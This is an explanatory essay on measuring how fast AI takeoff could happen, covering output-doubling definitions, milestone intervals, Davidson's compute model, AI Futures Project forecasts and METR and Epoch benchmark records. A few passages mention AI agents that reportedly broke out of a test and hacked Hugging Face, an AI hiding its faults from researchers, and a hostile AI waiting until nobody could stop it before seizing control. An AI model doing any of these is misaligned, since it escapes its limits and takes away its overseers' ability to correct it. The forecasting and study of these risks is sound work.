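World output still grows by roughly 3 percent a year, so no four-year doubling is under way. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in 131 billion dollars, about a tenth of one percent of world output. The share of American firms using AI is rising steadily but not explosively. It went from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

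AI's own growth has been close to Christiano's dividing line or above it. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. Anthropic earned more than three times as much in that quarter as in all of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Growth at both companies has slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140 percent in the second quarter and by about 47 percent in the third, a rate that would still multiply it by 4.7 over a year. OpenAI's run rate did not rise between the end of September and the end of November. Revenue is only a proxy for AI output, and a few quarters are too short a record to show whether the industry will end up above or below the line.

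Kokotajlo thinks that the first one-year doubling will come before the first four-year doubling, and that recent progress has made this more likely by bringing superintelligence closer. He expects superintelligence to double world output in a year or less. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore requires weaker AI to be widely used for long enough to double the economy first, and there isn't time for that if superintelligence is only a few years away. Another commenter doubts that superintelligence is near, but concluded that those who believe it is should also expect a fast takeoff. The transformation Christiano described has not happened yet, so anyone who expects a takeoff to finish soon expects one that he would call fast.

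The arithmetic supports them. Suppose the one-year doubling begins in January 2031. Output must then double between January 2027 and December 2030. If it grows by 3 percent in 2027, it has to grow by 25 percent in each of the remaining three years. If growth stays at 3 percent through 2028, output has to grow by 37 percent in each of the last two years. If growth stays there through 2029, output has to grow by 83 percent in 2030. Revenue growth points to a similar date. If the 131 billion dollars tripled every year, it would pass 10 trillion after four years, near the end of 2030, and only then approach the tens of trillions that Christiano expects before explosive growth.

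Christiano accepted much of this in 2021, when Yudkowsky asked whether his forecast would change if the decisive events came in 2025 rather than 2055. He replied that he would simply have been wrong. He has since said that people find a slow takeoff hard to imagine mainly because they can't picture transformative AI arriving in the 2030s instead of the 2020s. He considered the 2030s most likely.

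## Measuring takeoff by the time between milestones

World output may respond to AI late, perhaps after the events that matter most, so many forecasters measure takeoff by what AI systems can do. They choose two milestones in advance, such as AI that can do all of a company's programming and AI that is far better than the best people at everything, and measure the time between them.

The forecaster also has to define what counts as reaching each milestone: how often the AI must succeed, at what cost, who judges the work, and whether a system counts when its developer starts using it or when customers can. Anyone can then record the two dates and subtract. If the milestones are still in the future, the forecaster estimates the interval from the gap in capability between them and how fast AI is improving.

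Whether milestones are dated by internal use or by release can change the measured length of a takeoff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic started using its model Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and released it on 7 April. Those six weeks hardly matter if a takeoff lasts five years, but if it lasts three months, dating the start by release and the end by internal use would leave out almost half of it.

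A milestone can describe what AI is able to do or its effect on the world. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) uses "capabilities takeoff" for how quickly AI improves around human level and "impact takeoff" for how quickly its influence on the world grows. Regulation could make impact takeoff much slower than capabilities takeoff. Impact takeoff could also be much faster if rules kept AI out of the economy until a hostile system ignored them and seized control.

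### Chains of milestones

The time between two milestones gives an average speed. To see whether progress is accelerating, a forecaster needs at least three milestones and a reason to think the distances between them are comparable. Suppose AI passes four milestones, A to D, and each step takes half as long as the one before. The table compares two assumptions about how much harder each milestone is than the last, measured in factors of ten of some input to AI development.

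| Step | Time | Speed if every step is 2 factors of ten | Speed if the steps are 4, 2 and 1 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 24 months | 1 a year | 2 a year |
| B to C | 12 months | 2 a year | 2 a year |
| C to D | 6 months | 4 a year | 2 a year |

If the time between milestones halves at each step and the milestones are evenly spaced in capability, the speed of progress doubles each time. If each step instead adds half as much capability as the one before, AI is improving at a constant speed. Choosing later milestones that are closer together in capability can therefore make steady progress look explosive.

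A detailed scenario can supply expected times between milestones. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a dated story of how AI might develop. The group now compares the pace of real events with the pace in the story. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that real events were moving at about 65 percent of the story's pace. By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

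This shows whether AI is ahead of or behind what the group expected. It shows acceleration only if the group spaced the scenario's events correctly, and some of those events may not belong on the scale. The group's least accurate prediction was about public attention to AI, which has grown less than they expected. In a discussion under the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo agreed that they perhaps should have left it out, because public attention doesn't make AI improve faster.

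### Davidson's model: from a fifth of all tasks to all of them

Davidson's 2023 model is the most detailed example of this method. It measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when AI could readily automate 100 percent.

A cognitive task, in Davidson's definition, is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely. A plumber's cognitive tasks include working out what is wrong and deciding what to do about it. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020:

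weight of a task = what people earn by doing it ÷ everything people earn.

People earned roughly 50 trillion dollars a year, about half of world output, so a task that brought in 500 billion dollars a year would have a weight of 1 percent. AI that could do 20 percent of tasks by weight could do work worth about 10 trillion dollars a year.

"Readily" means that switching to AI would be profitable, and that an organization could finish the necessary engineering and reorganization within a year if it made this a priority. "Automate" means that enough copies of the AI can run to do the work. An AI system that can do half of all tasks has not automated them if the world's computers can run only one copy.

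The distance between the milestones is a gap in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer who uses 100 times as much computation, with algorithms that are 100 times as efficient, has 10,000 times as much effective compute. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, this is also Davidson's best guess for the gap: AI that can do everything needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI that can do a fifth. That is four factors of ten, and the conversion to time is a division:

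years = factors of ten in the gap ÷ factors of ten gained per year.

At a pace of one factor of ten a year, crossing the gap of four factors takes four years. If the pace instead rises by half each year because AI increasingly helps with the research, the first year covers 1 factor and the second covers 1.5, which leaves 1.5. The third year's pace is 2.25 factors a year, so the rest takes 1.5 ÷ 2.25, or two thirds of a year, for a total of about 2.7 years. If the pace rises smoothly rather than once a year, the total is about 2.4 years.

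Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, break the yearly gain down as follows, in factors of ten:

| Source of the gain | Decade before 2023 | While crossing the gap |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on computation | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper computation | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total per year | 1.0 | 1.3 |

He expected spending to grow more slowly as developers reached the limits of their budgets and of the world's supply of chips, but he expected AI's own work on algorithms and hardware to more than make up for this. The slides use a slightly smaller gap of 3.5 factors, which at 1.3 factors a year takes roughly three years to cross. An aggressive estimate, with a gap of 1 factor and a speed of 2 factors a year, gives six months. A conservative one, with a gap of 8 factors and a speed of 0.5 factors a year, gives sixteen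 years, 32 times as long. The gap estimates differ eightfold and the speed estimates fourfold, so the gap is the larger source of uncertainty.

One argument for a small gap compares human and chimpanzee brains. Humans have about three times as many synapses, and a chimpanzee probably couldn't do 20 percent of the tasks in human jobs even with ideal preparation. If tripling the size of an AI model has a similar effect, and the larger model also needs three times as much data, the gap is only about a factor of ten. It is also hard to automate only part of a job, because the tasks depend on one another and companies usually take decades to reorganize around a machine that does only some of them. AI that can take over a fifth of the work with little reorganization may therefore be nearly able to take over all of it.

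Davidson's argument for a large gap is that intelligence isn't a single scale. Computers are fast, run around the clock and store enormous amounts of information, and those strengths might let them do a fifth of all tasks long before they can do the rest. We may also have already automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, most of them in farming, with methods that were far from able to replace everyone. I find this historical argument stronger than the one about computers' strengths.

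 The comparison with chimpanzees assumes the single scale from the outset, as Davidson acknowledges.

He derived these probabilities from the model's output, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. He warned that new arguments could easily change them.

| Takeoff shorter than | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks only | All tasks, if AGI is much easier to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
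| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The interval is longer for AI research because it starts earlier. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, since there is plenty of code to learn from and researchers face few barriers to using AI in their own work. By the time AI can do 20 percent of all tasks, it can already do more than 20 percent of AI research and is speeding that research up. An interval that starts at 20 percent of AI research therefore includes the slower years before AI can do 20 percent of all tasks.

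The starting point of 20 percent is arbitrary, and the slides offer a measure that doesn't need a starting point. They give the pace of change at fixed times before the day AI can do everything. Ten years before that day, the computation that a dollar buys doubles every 3.1 years. The doubling time falls to 2.7 years at five years before, 1.2 years at two years before, and about four months at one year before.

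### Which of Davidson's inputs have aged

Davidson's median estimate was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 arithmetic operations. With his settings, his model predicted AGI in 2040. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Futures Model* that computation and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed. Updating Davidson's model for this moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

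Takeoff is also faster if AGI requires less computation, because this leaves less room for a large gap below the requirement. The last column of the table shows Davidson's probabilities for a requirement of about 10^31 operations. In 2023, Kokotajlo set the requirement lower, at 3 × 10^29, narrowed the gap to 100-fold and doubled the returns to software research. With these settings, the model projected that AI would automate 4 percent of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32 percent in 2026, with runaway growth in mid-2028.

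Davidson also took AI's small economic effect, less than 100 billion dollars a year, as a sign that it couldn't readily do even 1 percent of tasks. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has since reached 131 billion dollars. One percent of tasks would be worth about 500 billion dollars a year, so revenue is still too low to show that AI can readily do that share, although customers may get more value from AI than they pay for.

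The start of Davidson's interval has become harder to date. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on OpenAI's GDPval, a test of realistic tasks from many occupations, but that AI's economic effects remained muted. A forecaster who relied on GDPval might conclude that AI had passed 20 percent long ago, while one who looked at workplaces would conclude that it was nowhere near that level. Davidson's word "readily" was meant to settle such cases, but applying it requires judging how much reorganization each job would need.

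The unit for measuring the distance between milestones is also in doubt. Lifland and colleagues increasingly question whether training computation can be treated as a single number that determines what AI can do. Their website now shows progress on an index that combines many tests, although their underlying model still uses effective compute.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project replaced percentages of tasks with a chain of milestones, most of them about AI research:

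- An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* can do all AI research and makes human researchers obsolete.
- A *superintelligent AI researcher* exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the margin by which that person exceeds the median one.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
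- An *artificial superintelligence* exceeds the best people by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The last definition quantifies "far beyond human level". If the median professional scores 50 on some scale and the best person scores 80, a superintelligence has to score 140. This figure is meaningful only if the scale still measures ability at that level, which a test with a maximum score of 100 would not.

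In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30 percent chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60 percent chance of doing so in under three years. The model's own figures were 26 and 43 percent. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that he raised them mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Davidson gives similar odds, but for an interval that ends at AGI. He separately guesses that superintelligence would follow within a year.

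The group shortened its forecasts in 2026. In the April update, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update shortened the forecasts slightly again and introduced a method based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

The simple version of that method subtracts 1 from the uplift, so that no help from AI counts as zero, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

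The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows well. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. A study by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The same calculation puts the automated coder in September 2027 if the uplift today is 4, and in May 2029 if it is 1.2.

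The August update also made the modeled takeoff somewhat slower. Earlier versions had ignored the time developers need to train a new model before they can benefit from better algorithms. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, adjusted his interval from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI by hand. Because automated chip research would make very long takeoffs unlikely, he capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, with equal probability, so at most half of his simulations can last more than five years. He also gave each simulation a one-in-four chance of a six-month minimum to allow for unknown delays.

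All of these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues made this explicit in August. Their earlier documentation had implied that they allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but they hadn't thought much about these, and some of them had assumed there would be none. If a company pauses training for a year, the actual time between milestones can be longer than forecast without showing that the forecast was wrong.

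### Why medians cannot be subtracted

Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a 2026 interview. His April median for the automated coder is mid-2028. Even if both medians are up to date, the half year between them isn't necessarily the time he expects between the two milestones.

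Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has a popular pair of questions with the same problem. In late July 2026, its list of questions on AGI showed a median of 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The dates are a little over four years apart. But suppose there are just three possible futures, all equally likely:

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Interval |
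|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2027 | 2032 | 5 years |
| Future B | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| Future C | 2033 | 2034 | 1 year |
| Median | 2028 | 2032 | 1 year |

The medians are four years apart, but the median interval is one year. The gap between the medians can also be shorter than the median interval. If the futures ran from 2027 to 2032, from 2028 to 2034 and from 2030 to 2031, the medians would still be 2028 and 2032, but the median interval would be five years. The two published dates don't show which start goes with which end. On Metaculus, about 1,800 people answered one question and about 1,900 answered the other.

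Subtracting one milestone's average date from another's gives the average interval between them, but averages are of little use here because a few forecasts for the next century can dominate them, and any chance that a milestone never arrives leaves them undefined. It is better to ask people for the interval directly, or to simulate both dates in the same run, as the AI Futures Project does.

### Cotra's yardstick: years of progress per year

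In 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI, proposed measuring takeoff by the pace of progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace over the last twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress at the baseline pace would fit into each calendar year.

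For example, if batteries have been storing 5 percent more energy per kilogram each year, ten years of progress in one year would be a gain of 63 percent (1.05^10 − 1). Grace's measure of discontinuities uses the same unit, but to describe a single jump instead of a sustained rate of progress.

Cotra describes a fast view in which AI improves itself to far beyond human level within months, then needs only months, weeks or days to invent what would have taken people centuries. In the slow view, AI first has to automate the factories and power plants that supply it, so technology speeds up more gradually, though the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Many people who doubt that AI is very dangerous expect no takeoff at all. They think automated science might speed up technological progress modestly, or only keep it from slowing down.

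Wiblin quotes Cotra as saying there is a good chance of 10,000 years' worth of progress by 2050, which would average about 400 years of progress per calendar year.

Her measure avoids arguments about whether a system is really AGI. It also captures disagreements that are missed by comparing only the dates when people expect AGI. Two people can both expect it in 2028 and still differ a hundredfold about technological progress in 2030. However, the measure would give poor warning of a fast takeoff. On the fast view, physical technology hardly changes while AI is improving itself, so the measure would start to move only after superintelligence existed.

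### How the choice of pair changes the verdict

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* gives his odds for several intervals. All of them start from AGI, which he defines as AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs.

| From AGI to | 25% chance it takes less than | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI obviously smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
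| AI that actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No figure |
| AI that could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| The point where people could no longer stop a hostile AI | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander's median takeoff lasts four years if measured to genius-level AI and ten if measured to a century of technological progress in a year, which would be 100 on Cotra's measure. In his typical future, AI surpasses every human genius before ordinary offices have finished adopting the earlier version that could do their work. Davidson also expected adoption to lag behind capability. He thought AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of tasks to being able to do all of them, but about ten to go from actually doing 20 percent to doing more than 95 percent, provided it was aligned.

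The starting point matters just as much. Suppose AI can do half of all knowledge work in 2027, 90 percent in 2031 and all of it in 2033, and becomes superintelligent in 2034. Takeoff then lasts seven years, three years or one year, depending on which of these levels counts as AGI. Two people who expect this same progress may therefore give 2027 and 2033 as the date of AGI because they define it differently. Cotra suspects that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version in mind, so they seem to expect a longer takeoff than they would with a stricter definition.

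Even when a milestone seems well defined, its forecast date can depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey that Kokotajlo and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap reflects how people respond to questions more than how AI will develop.

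### Warning time

A government's warning time runs from when senior officials first become alarmed to when AI could seize control. It can be much longer or shorter than takeoff. If officials take notice three years before AGI and takeoff lasts a month, they have three years and a month to act. They would have only one year if they ignored a ten-year takeoff until its last year.

The start of warning time is hard to date because people notice at different times. Kokotajlo testified to a United States Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's website, but a hearing doesn't prove that the officials who control policy are convinced. In the project's scenario, China's leadership recognizes the importance of AGI and consolidates the country's AI companies by mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues judge that this hasn't happened yet. The public may notice even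 later. One reader of their update argued that most people ignored or dismissed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, while governments and employees of AI companies took it seriously.

A disaster might make everyone notice at once, but Alexander gives only a 50 percent chance that, before the point of no return, an AI incident will frighten people as much as the 2001 terrorist attacks or the arrival of COVID did. One reason for doubt is that a sufficiently intelligent hostile AI would wait until nobody could stop it.

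How much warning time is enough depends on what people need to do with it. In the 2026 interview, Kokotajlo said that a few months would probably be too short to make superintelligence safe, and that even a decade might not be enough if only humans did the research. Researchers may have to stop and restart training several times, and an AI that understands its situation could hide its faults from them. Davidson says that the most valuable safety work may be possible only late, on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. A government could therefore have several years of warning but only a few months to do that work.

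### What makes a pair usable

A usable milestone has to be observable. Davidson concedes that his percentages of tasks mostly can't be measured directly, at least for now. The automated coder milestone depends on what a company would do if it had to choose between its programmers and its AI, a choice no company is likely to face. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone with more obvious consequences, an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people. Cotra thinks this is plausible within five to ten years. Reaching it would matter enormously, but nobody could confirm it by removing people.

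People also need to be able to date a milestone when it arrives, without reinterpreting it afterward. *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to require real intelligence, a machine passes it, and people decide that the test never required intelligence. This happened with chess and with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Writing down the pass mark and who will judge beforehand preserves the date, even if people later change their minds about what the result means.

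Finally, the length of the interval should help someone decide what to do. The Metaculus questions have published criteria and will produce dates, but it is unclear what a minister should do differently if the gap is three years instead of five. A pair of milestones based on coding uplift would be more useful, such as the day AI doubles programmers' speed at a leading company and the day it makes them ten times as fast. With a doubling time of five months, the interval would be about sixteen months, and a government could decide now which safeguards it wanted in place before the second date. Kokotajlo has said he would like to see a good uplift study every six months. Even the start of this interval is currently in dispute, since Anthropic's survey suggests that its programmers passed double speed by April 2026, while METR's results put programmers well short of it.

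## What the record of AI tests shows so far

Staff surveys and hypothetical layoffs make poor milestones. Tests work better because each has a fixed set of tasks and a rule for passing, so anyone can pick two scores and look up when AI first reached each. METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI can do, based on how long they take a person. Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph* that the AI Futures Project has called it the best available test for extrapolating to very capable AI, though he thinks we can learn almost nothing from it.

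### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than twenty hours.

To time a task, METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to do it as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours, because √(1 × 4) = 2. Because the professionals have never seen the project before, a two-hour task is two hours of work for a new hire, and someone who already knew the code might be quicker, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

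Each AI then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes. These values imply a β of about 0.6, and the curve predicts success on 74 percent of two-hour tasks and 40 percent of 24-hour tasks. Because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small error in the measured success rate changes the estimated horizon a lot. If the model had succeeded 5 percentage points more often on tasks of about 12 hours, its 50 percent horizon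 would have been about 17 hours.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long the AI can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The even chance of success at the horizon is an average, and individual tasks can differ widely from it. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

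In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three overlapping periods. The last column converts them to yearly growth.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth of the horizon per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Superexponential growth would produce a shrinking doubling time. But the later periods contain fewer models, and the estimates depend on which tasks METR includes. With its earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling times were 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the scores of old models such as GPT-4 and raised those of recent ones such as GPT-5, which made the trend steeper. METR also tested the shape of the trend on models released up to March 2025, and an exponential curve fit much better than one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Poleg's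 *The Task Horizon* reports a later fit to METR's results, with doubling times of about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023. Growth has probably been faster since 2023, but the 89-day figure is too uncertain to support a forecast on its own.

### From one hour to eight

The interval method needs milestones, and doublings of the horizon are a natural choice. With METR's values from January, plus Opus 4.6, the first released models to reach one, two, four and eight hours were these:

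| Horizon | First released model | Release date | Time since the last milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) | 24 February 2025 | |
| 2 hours | OpenAI's o3 (121 minutes) | 16 April 2025 | 51 days |
| 4 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) | 24 November 2025 | 222 days |
| 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) | 5 February 2026 | 73 days |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty term that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026). *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) reproduces the corrected results, which put o3 at 119.7 minutes, 18 seconds short of two hours. That makes GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025 with a horizon of 203 minutes, the first model past two hours. The steps become 164, 109 and 73 days, which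 look like smooth acceleration, whereas the uncorrected figures, taken literally, showed progress that was fast, then slow, then fast again.

Neither pattern is reliable. METR's error range for o3 runs from 73 to 192 minutes, so its true value could be on either side of two hours. AI may have reached the four-hour milestone as early as August 2025 or as late as February 2026, because GPT-5's range extends above four hours and the ranges for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 extend below it. Even the eight-hour milestone depends on which tasks are included. When METR left out the roughly 15 percent of its tasks that are public, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

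Release dates add their own irregularities, even if the underlying growth is steady. Suppose the best horizon was exactly one hour on 24 February 2025 and doubled every 100 days after that, and that companies released each model in Donahue's table on its actual date, with a horizon exactly on the trend. The trend would pass two, four and eight hours on days 100, 200 and 300, but the next releases after those dates would be on days 162, 267 and 346. Someone who looked only at released models would see the three marks passed at intervals of 162, 105 and 79 days.

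That is almost the same as the corrected record, though growth never sped up. Adding Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which METR measured only with its older tasks, changes the steps to 135, 82 and 129 days. The steps depend heavily on when companies released models.

Measuring growth over a longer interval reduces the effect of release dates but not of measurement error. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the corrected horizon grew twelvefold in 346 days, or one doubling every 97 days. But the error range for Opus 4.6 is about 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 57 to 144 days. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact.

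The post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the test doesn't clearly separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a plainly better model released fifteen months later, because their error ranges overlap. In a note from METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors agrees that many people overstate its precision but still believes the core results. Growth over several years is far larger than the errors, so the record supports the claim that horizons have doubled every few months, but it can't show whether a particular doubling took two months or seven.

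### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score for each AI. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each AI by finding the values that best fit all the results together. It can add new tests when old ones become too easy, so the index can outlast any single test. The unit is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

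The same method of dating milestones gives a more regular result here:

| Index score | First released model | Release date | Time since the last milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | |
| 130 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 437 days |
| 140 | o1 | 17 December 2024 | 207 days |
| 150 | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 233 days |

The pace roughly doubled in the spring of 2024 and then stayed about the same. Epoch's own fit gives a similar result, with growth 90 percent faster after April 2024. Epoch also finds that growth in METR's horizons sped up, but by only 40 percent and from October 2024. Both changes came around the time companies began to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A change in method is therefore a plausible explanation, and such a change may not happen again.

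Growth has since stayed close to that pace. Epoch AI puts it at 14 points a year since September 2024, using data to 1 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is a gain of 17 points over GPT-5 in 13 months, or about 16 points a year.

Evidence from inside one company, by contrast, suggests that progress has sped up. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining its internal data and reported on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's progress, on an index the company itself uses, has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI's help with research.

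The faster growth is hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of growth. He thinks this account no longer holds once unreleased Anthropic models are included.

The two results can both be right because they measure different things. Epoch's figure follows the best public model from any company, while METR's follows only Anthropic and includes unreleased models. In November 2025 Anthropic's best model was also four points behind Google's on Epoch's index, so some of Anthropic's faster progress may have been catching up, which would not speed up the frontier.

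METR has doubts about its own figure as well. Anthropic's index may exaggerate the gains because it relies on tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The report is a reason to expect the public indexes to speed up, but they had not clearly done so by September.

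### Two tests that went from near zero to near full marks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

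The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch had found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it replaced Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The change in problems makes the rise look slightly larger than it was. Even if errors had made 42 percent of the original 50 problems impossible to get right, the early systems would have solved two or three of the remaining 29, or about 9 percent.

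Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The test consists of small interactive puzzles, like unfamiliar video games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When it launched in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5 percent (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent on 24 July (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for the model, both dated 3 September. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that passes information between the puzzle and the AI. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the AI remembers. The paper treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models. The 37-point difference is larger than Opus 5's total score six weeks earlier, so a record that mixed the two harnesses would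 show a jump that did not come from any improvement in the model.

Both tests are also unrepresentative in a way that makes jumps in the score more likely. People write a new test because AI has mastered the old ones, so they choose problems that current systems can't do, and the score starts near zero. If the problems are about equally hard, the score rises quickly once AI reaches that level. METR's tasks, by contrast, range in length from seconds to more than a day, so some are always about as hard as AI can manage.

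### Why the same progress can look smooth or sudden

Researchers argued about this problem earlier in the debate over *emergent abilities*. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined these as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On multi-digit arithmetic, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then improved steeply.

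Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring caused most of the steepness. An answer with one wrong digit had counted as a complete failure. When they measured how far each answer was from the right one, the same models improved smoothly with size.

Suppose a task has ten steps, the AI succeeds at each with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the task is p^10.

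| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 50 to 70 percent adds less than 3 points to the whole-task score, while raising it from 70 to 90 percent adds 32. Someone who sees only finished tasks will therefore report a long period without progress, followed by a sudden gain in the AI's ability.

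Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many sudden jumps in AI test scores are predictable, but the jumps may still matter. A customer who needs a working program can't use one that is 90 percent correct, so the economic effect may follow the whole-task score and arrive suddenly. Measuring performance on each step gives earlier warning, but it requires knowing in advance which steps matter, which is much easier for multiplication than for a research project.

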